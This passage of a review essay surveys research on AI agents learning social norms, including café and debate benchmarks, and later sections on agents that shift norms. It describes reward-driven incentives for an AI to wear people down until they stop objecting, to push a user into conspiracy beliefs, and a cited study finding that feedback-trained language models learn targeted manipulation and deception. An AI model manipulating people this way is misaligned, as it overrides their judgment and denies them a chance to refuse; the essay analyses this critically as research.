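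These figures mix two abilities. A model may have worked out that it must use "true" exactly twice and still lose count while writing.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues next gave the background agents habits unrelated to the norm. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but agents also used stars and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's module correctly identified the lightning bolt but then wrote a rule that required all four.

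This was typical. Modules that followed the norm better also tended to copy the habits more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Psychologists call such copying over-imitation when children do it.

For Direct Edit, the finding isn't very damaging, because its instructions are to match the patterns in the conversations, and the habits are among those patterns. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules are better evidence, since their design is supposed to make them attend to sanctions. They copied somewhat less, but they still copied. (The Theory of Mind module does have an excuse. It receives the other agents' messages without speaker labels, which makes it harder to notice that only one agent has a particular habit.)

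A newcomer that copies everything, putting the lightning bolt, the star and both words in every message, always gets an answer, so it also never learns which of the four matters. It could find out with two tests, first including only two of the four to see whether anyone replies, and then trying just one item from the pair that must contain the norm. This would risk one or two refusals.

Copying everything can also hide a change in the norm. A newcomer that used both stars and lightning bolts would not notice if the group began to require stars instead of lightning bolts. If the group began to refuse messages with lightning bolts, the newcomer would not know which of its four additions to drop.

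To test whether the models would be more selective about what they copied when copying had a drawback, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps. The newcomer and its module were both told about the limit. Compliance and accuracy fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than half. Preschool children do better in comparable experiments, copying fewer pointless actions when doing so has a drawback.

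### Two hundred steps in a café

In the debate, a refusal does not show what the newcomer did wrong. *NormGym* gives much clearer evidence. The newcomer moves around a grid laid out as a café, with five to nine scripted agents, and must reach a place such as the counter or a chair and then leave. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red X appears next to it for one step, visible to everyone.

Formally, this is a mixed-observability MDP, in which the newcomer sees the situation *s* but not the norm *n*\*. The sanction for agent *j* is:

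ωⱼ = 1 − wⱼ(s, **a**, s′)

Here wⱼ is 1 if the norm permits agent *j*'s move and 0 if it doesn't. The formula includes **a**, the actions of all the agents, because some norms depend on what others are doing. The norm doesn't affect which moves are possible, so the newcomer can't discover it by having a move blocked.

The reward is the task reward minus λω, as described earlier. Each of the two goals adds 10, each step subtracts 0.1 and each collision subtracts 5. With λ = 20, a single violation cancels the reward for reaching both goals.

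Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms of four kinds:

- 12 access norms, such as leaving only by the left door
- 11 procedure norms, such as moving only on even-numbered turns
- 16 coordination norms, such as queueing in a zigzag
- 11 allocation norms, such as having no more than two agents in a marked zone

If the newcomer had this list, six well-chosen yes-or-no observations would be enough to identify the norm, since 2⁶ = 64. Without it, the newcomer first has to think of the right kind of rule.

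The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step it gets a picture of the café and a list of positions, chooses a move, and writes down its current belief about the norm and how confident it is. At least one of the other agents breaks the norm, so the newcomer can see sanctions. After the 200 steps, its belief is frozen, and it goes through three test episodes in the same café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library, with new goals and starting positions. The shortest route always breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without a violation.

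### The results

| Newcomer | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new place | Task success, same café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
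| Deep reinforcement learning, simple network | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Deep reinforcement learning, image network | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| Best human on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

Task success gives half credit for reaching one goal. Developers have since released stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so current models may well score higher than 55.3%.

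When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose by 47 percentage points, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. The strongest models had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of episodes with queueing norms, compared with 21% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better with allocation norms. Gemini 3.1 Pro never succeeded with a procedure norm in either setting.

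The human figure in the table counts only the best of about four people per norm, since 50 people each tried two of the 25 norms. If each person had a 41% chance of mastering any given norm, at least one of the four would master it about 88% of the time. So the figure shows that people can solve most of these problems, but not that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

The deep reinforcement learning agents trained for a million steps on each norm but still did badly. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they completed the task in the familiar café almost every time. With the penalties, they waited on about 55% of their steps and did nothing but wait in about a fifth of the test episodes. This makes sense given the rewards, because waiting for 100 steps gives a total reward of −10, while reaching both goals in 30 steps with two violations gives 20 − 3 − 40 = −23. An agent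 that hasn't yet found a permitted route does better by standing still, much like the Pac-Man that stayed on its starting square.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

The stronger models' beliefs about the norm improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm and being penalised for it. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after it watched others comply.

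In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded at step 40 that agents had to stay more than six cells away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this rule, none of which drew a sanction. The model kept its belief until step 96, when it received a penalty itself. In contrast, most of the human participants reported learning at least as much from watching others as from their own penalties.

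Part of the difference may come from how the test presents the evidence. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the violation appears in words in its prompt, and its written memory keeps up to five of these violations after they drop out of the ten-step history. When another agent breaks the norm, the only sign is the red X in the picture. The written memory records where that agent was but not that anyone sanctioned it, so a model that overlooks the X, or doesn't mention it in its notes, can't go back to it later. The test would be worth repeating with both kinds of violation in the written record. The 173 moves are harder to explain this way, because the model only had to notice that agents kept walking close to each other without getting an X.

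The models also inferred rules that didn't exist, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian learner did. In Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the separate rules were spurious. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added a route to the exit and areas to avoid.

This resembles the over-imitation in the debates, but another of Li and colleagues' experiments is more encouraging. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of them. It may have done better than the models in the debates because it is much stronger, or because it already found these norms easy. *NormGym* also marks each violation when it happens, which makes it easier to tell a habit from a rule.

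### What fine-tuning changed

Li and colleagues also tried to train the missing skill into a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B. They used 33 of the norms for training and tested the model on the other 17, always with norms of the same kind as those in its training. They compared four training tasks:

| Training task | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Joint success with new norms |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0% |
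| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6%, 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted action | 26.0%, 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge another agent's move | 53.4%, 79.9% | 0% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 39.7%, 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model got much better at every training task, but this helped little when it had to learn a new norm by taking part. The best result was 7 successes in 51 episodes. After training, the model's beliefs still barely changed when it saw others comply or receive sanctions. A larger model might gain more from the training.

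### Does any test change the norm midway?

In both tests the norm stays fixed while the newcomer learns it, as the unknown does in a standard Bayes-adaptive MDP. The tests therefore measure how well models learn a norm, but not how well they would adapt if it changed. Li and colleagues list changing norms among the features of real communities that they left out.

The results give some reasons for concern. A model whose beliefs settle within 50 steps might be slow to react to a change at step 100, at least until it was penalized itself. In the debates, a late change could keep the newcomer from learning the new norm, because by then it would seldom just watch, and each message that followed the old norm would get "No response." instead of an example of the new one. The newcomer would be in much the same position as the lift robot that only waits.

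A third test from 2026 has the same limit. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026), small models talked to a simulated person from one of five countries, who would grant a request only if the model respected local customs. A judge scored each conversation from −1 to 1. After each conversation, the model wrote down the norms it had inferred, and it saw the relevant notes the next time. All six models improved with this method, called reflective memory. The average score of the best model, Gemma 4 E4B, rose from 0.13 to 0.34. With 15 invented norms, such as showing special respect to children instead of seniors, its score rose from −0.42 to −0.03.

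This does not necessarily conflict with the failure of memory alone in the debates, because the newcomer there had only a record of past conversations, while Liu and colleagues had their models state the norms explicitly and told them their scores. Their approach is closer to the Infer + Edit module. Their system never deletes notes, so if a custom changed, the old notes would remain next to the new ones.

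In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), language models must discover a hidden rule in a game with other agents, but the rule stays the same for all five trials of an episode. No test from 2026 appears to switch a social norm partway through and measure how language models respond. Several tests do switch other kinds of rules. For example, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without notice after five correct answers in a row.

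Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave models three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked at any time, and changed the working group without telling them. After a switch to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 did not call the working group on 13% of its turns, compared with 34% to 57% for three other models. GPT-5.5 did well largely by calling several groups at once. This is a sensible way to hedge with software, but a robot at a lift door can't do the same because it has to choose between sharing the lift and waiting.

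Ye also told the models to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch after a failure. With this advice, GPT-5.5's score for sticking to the working group after every change rose from 0.14 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two of the weaker models hardly improved. The same advice would make a lift robot too quick to switch, since a single mistaken objection would stop it sharing.

The best evidence that a language model can notice an unannounced change comes from *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026). An agent places objects on a machine to find out which ones make it light up. At first, the machine needs two particular objects together. After three successes the rule changes, and a different object works alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, already an old model by the end of 2026, found the new rule in 79 of the 81 episodes in which it saw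 evidence of the change. In 12 of 110 episodes it answered too early to see any. When the new rule was harder and required three objects, its accuracy fell to 80%. Unlike testing a social norm, trying a wrong combination of objects doesn't annoy anyone.

Newer models can also write programs that adapt. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote a program for a cooking game in which the player has to learn how a partner responds to its signals. If the partner responds to a signal differently than before, the program discards the responses it has learned for every signal and starts again. This lets it react quickly to a real change, but a single mistake by the partner also makes it start over.

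## Agents that can change the norm, or be exploited for adapting to it

So far, the hospital robot has followed norms that people changed for their own reasons, but a robot that shares lifts every day also affects what people consider normal. Suppose people would object to the next 20 shared rides and then stop minding. A robot that keeps sharing loses a total of 80 in reward on those 20 rides and gains 1 on every ride after that, while a robot that waits earns 0. Over more than 100 trips, the robot earns more reward by wearing passengers down than by respecting the norm.

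This behaviour arises without anyone designing it if the norm is part of the state, each ride is scored by the norm in force that day, the robot plans far enough ahead, and the robot's own actions can change the norm.

### Rewards that the agent can move

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model for cases like this, the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP). It adds a set Θ of possible reward functions to the usual states and actions. Each θ in Θ stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge an action, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function becomes:

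T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The agent's action *a* can therefore change the person's θ as well as the physical state. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which can score any action, even one the agent takes while the person has a different θ. Ordinary state augmentation has no notation for such a score, so it tends to hide the question of whose judgment should count.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original views.

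| Who judges | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

If Bob judges each step by the views he holds at the time, showing him the theories for ten steps earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, while doing nothing earns 100. But judged by his original views, showing him the theories for ten steps earns −1,000. No policy is best under both reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous.

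### Eight ways of keeping score

They compare eight objectives, which differ in who judges each action:

| Objective | Who judges | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
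| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Can still cause harmful influence, and gives up on helping people improve on their natural course |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that moment, but the AI may not affect how they change | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person at that moment, counting only the next step | Serves clickbait that pleases now and disappoints later |
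| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | The designer may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

An AI that optimizes a person's initial reward can still change that person in unsafe ways, even though it gains nothing by changing the standard used to judge it. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he then rates every step at −10.

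Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues study a broad class of problems with two reward functions. They prove that an AI maximising real-time reward always has an incentive to influence the person over a long enough period, if the person's average reward is higher after their reward function changes than it could be without the change. A short horizon removes this incentive but creates an incentive for clickbait.

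They also doubt that any formula could identify the right objective from the rewards alone. In their example, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges. Her rewards are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of Diana's nudges and object to Bob's conspiracy theories, so the model leaves out whatever distinguishes the two cases.

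### From one person to a community

Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could also represent the combined preferences of a society. In the lift example, θ would be the hospital's norm. With final reward, a robot that initially faced disapproval would keep sharing the lift until passengers stopped objecting, even if it had as few as 20 trips to make, because all its earlier rides would count as acceptable under the final norm. With initial reward, it would always wait rather than share, even if people came to accept sharing by themselves.

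A ParetoUD robot would also wait forever, because the disapproving reward function gives every shared ride −4, even when everyone accepts them. This seems too strict for pure conventions. People who drive on the right at home don't usually think drivers in Britain are wrong to drive on the left. If each reward function took the local convention into account, they could all reward the agent for following it. Norms about harm are different, since someone who thinks a robot endangers patients will probably still think so even if the other passengers accept the robot.

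A short-sighted robot does best here. It waits while people disapprove, because it would lose 4 by sharing the next ride, and it shares once it knows that they don't mind. But it may never find out that a ban has ended. Testing a norm and eroding it both involve accepting a loss now for a gain later, so a designer who gives the robot enough foresight to test norms also enables it to erode them.

Communities also differ from Bob. One robot may have little effect on a community's norm, but a company can run thousands of copies. If 20 objections are enough to exhaust a whole hospital, a fleet of 50 robots recovers its losses once each robot has made two trips. A company that supplied a quarter of a community's agents could use a software update to turn them into a committed minority like the ones that overturned conventions in Centola and colleagues' experiments.

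A combined θ can also hide what happened to individuals. If everyone who objects to robots starts taking the stairs, the remaining passengers will accept every ride. The norm will seem to have changed, although nobody has changed their mind.

### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

Some experimental evidence suggests that training can produce this kind of influence. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that language models trained on user feedback, such as a thumbs up, can learn targeted manipulation to get good ratings, and that standard evaluations may miss it. The users were simulated individuals, so the result doesn't show that a model would try to change a community's norms. But an agent that learns from the absence of sanctions has a similar incentive to influence the people whose reactions it learns from.

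In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) discuss the DR-MDP and argue that an AI cannot avoid influencing people and that this influence is not always bad. They criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, a weakness that Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge. Kanwal and Tran instead propose that the AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits. It should not set the person's short-term wants against their deeper values. The person should endorse what happened when they look back. The AI should not change them too much or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

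The limit on the amount of change is the easiest to write down:

Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step *t*

Here Δₜ is the distance between people's expected preferences with the AI and under some baseline, B is the total distance allowed over all steps, and δ is the most allowed at any one step. Because the distances add up, even a small lasting change eventually exceeds a fixed total. If robots permanently raised acceptance of sharing by one percentage point, they would use up an allowance of 50 points after 50 steps. The agent would also need to predict its effects on preferences, which is hard near a tipping point.

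Judging a change in hindsight has the same problem as judging it by final reward, since a converted Bob may endorse his conversion. The limit on factual error would have to catch that case. Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical sketch without experiments, and leave open how to choose the baseline, the distances and the allowances. They expect groups to be even harder, because people's preferences also affect each other.

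### Two agents with different ideas of fairness

Others can take advantage of an agent that adapts readily. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that have to cooperate after different organisations have trained them separately.

Suppose robots from companies A and B need to agree on a delivery schedule. The first schedule is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, while the second is worth 2 to each. If they don't agree, both get 0. The first schedule has the higher total value and the second is more equal, so each company can defend its preferred schedule as fair. Stastny and colleagues call this an asymmetric bargaining problem.

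In tests of existing learning methods on two games of this kind, agents did slightly worse with an unfamiliar partner that had the same idea of fairness than with the partner they had trained with, and much worse with one that had a different idea. In a game about collecting coins, some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished the partner.

Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a set of compliant policies, a rule for detecting deviations, and policies for punishing them. A norm-adaptive policy can follow more than one norm, depending on what has happened so far. Their norm-adaptive agent has a list of fairness principles, such as "maximise the total" and "avoid inequality". If its partner seems to be following a different principle, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes the partner only if it detects cheating.

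This helped a lot. In the simpler game, cooperation broke down only when the two agents' lists shared no principle, and otherwise the results were close to the best achievable. In the coin game, cooperation improved significantly if at least one agent was adaptive.

### Why flexibility invites exploitation

In the delivery example, a flexible robot accepts either schedule, while a stubborn one insists on the schedule its company prefers. Two flexible robots settle on each schedule half the time. Ignoring the few rounds they need to agree, the average payoffs are:

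| | B is flexible | B is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| A is flexible | A gets 3, B gets 1.5 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
| A is stubborn | A gets 4, B gets 1 | Both get 0 |

If company A knows that B's robot is flexible, it does best by making its own robot stubborn. The same goes for B. But if both companies reason this way, neither gets anything.

Stastny and colleagues show that better training can't fully remove this trade-off. Suppose each schedule is an equilibrium, so neither robot can gain by being the only one to depart from it. Then if both robots insist on their own schedules, A can't get more than the 2 it would get under B's schedule, and B can't get more than the 1 it would get under A's. To reliably do better against stubborn partners than it would by insisting, a robot has to give way to them, which gives them a reason to be stubborn.

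The experiments leave out much of what makes social norms difficult. The agents know each other's rewards, the designer writes the list of principles, and a fixed procedure determines when the agent switches principles.

But the hospital robot has a similar weakness. A doctor who wanted the lift to herself could permanently stop the short-sighted Bayesian robot from sharing it by pretending to be annoyed twice. The robot that averages its whole record is harder to fool, but it responds just as slowly to sincere objections as to fake ones. Counting how many different people object would help, as would checking with a recognised authority, such as a Model Specification Institution, before making a lasting change.

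### A learner that chooses the norm

Some agents might have the job of choosing norms. In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, a work-in-progress paper from the Adaptive and Learning Agents (ALA) workshop, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) train a learner to do this for a simulated population of 100.

Members of the population meet in pairs, and one member of each pair can help the other. If they help, the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 10. Some members always help, some never do, and the rest help only those with a good reputation. Everyone else then judges the potential helper. A norm assigns a good or bad reputation to each of four actions: helping a good person, refusing a good person, helping a bad person, and refusing a bad person. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible norms.

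At each step, the learner sees a sample of interactions and picks the norm that the population will use next. At most one member then switches strategy, usually by copying someone who is doing better. The learner's reward is the level of cooperation.

Pires and colleagues identify three difficulties. First, the reward depends on what the whole population does, which the learner affects only indirectly. Second, the population keeps adapting, so the effect of a norm changes over time. Third, the learner sees what people do but not their strategies. With 100 members, there are 5,151 possible mixes of the three strategies, and a refusal to help could come from someone who never helps or from someone shunning a person with a bad reputation.

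More observations generally led to more cooperation. A learner that saw one interaction per step did about as well as choosing norms at random. With 1,000 interactions per step, it could guide the population to cooperation from many more starting points, but not from populations made up mostly of members who always help and members who never do. Training was difficult because populations often got stuck with almost nobody helping, and the learner then forgot what to do in other situations. Running several populations in parallel gave better results.

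Even the learners with many observations did worse than keeping one good norm throughout, such as Stern Judging. Stern Judging approves of helping good people and refusing to help bad ones, and disapproves of everything else. So these preliminary results don't yet justify letting a learner keep changing a norm that works.

Pires and colleagues' learner does avoid one of the lift robot's bad incentives. Its reward measures how much people help each other, so it gains nothing by making them approve of its choices. This is close to what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged reward, because someone has decided that cooperation is what matters. The learner would receive just as much reward if people cooperated to fix prices.

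### Which influence is legitimate

People change norms too, by arguing, protesting, setting an example and passing laws. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that governments can lead changes in culture. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, new rules sometimes came before changes in informal norms about social distancing. AI systems already influence norms as well. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) mentions moderation algorithms that define acceptable behaviour online and recommendation systems that affect what information people see. So it would be odd to object to a hospital robot merely because it affected the hospital's customs.

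A ban on all influence could also protect bad norms. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing an AI with a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction.

How the robot changes the norm seems to matter more than whether it does. Suppose waiting for empty lifts delays urgent medicines. The robot could report the delays to the ward manager, who consults staff and patients and then allows it to share lifts, or it could keep sharing lifts until people gave up objecting. Both might lead to the same norm and future rewards, but only the first gives people accurate information and a chance to refuse.

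Leibo and colleagues describe how communities change laws and other explicit norms deliberately, using secondary rules, which are rules about how to change rules. An agent that proposes a change through such a procedure leaves the decision to others. Whether an agent does this is a fairly good test of whether its influence on an explicit norm is acceptable, although a procedure can itself be unfair, and an agent could mislead the people who run it.

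It is less useful for customs, which have no official procedure. People influence each other's customs by how they behave, and an agent can't avoid doing the same. Even a robot that always waits suggests to newcomers that robots are supposed to wait. But a person who flouts a custom usually acts alone and has to live with the disapproval, whereas a company can send in a thousand robots that feel no embarrassment. It therefore makes more sense to limit the combined influence of all an agent's copies than to limit each copy separately.

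A designer can also reduce the incentive by scoring rides according to the norm that would have held without the robot, as in the natural shifts objective. The robot would then gain nothing by wearing passengers down. However, a strict version of this scoring would also ignore a ruling the ward manager made because of the robot's report. The designer would have to make an exception for changes that people adopted knowingly, and someone other than the robot would have to decide which changes qualify.
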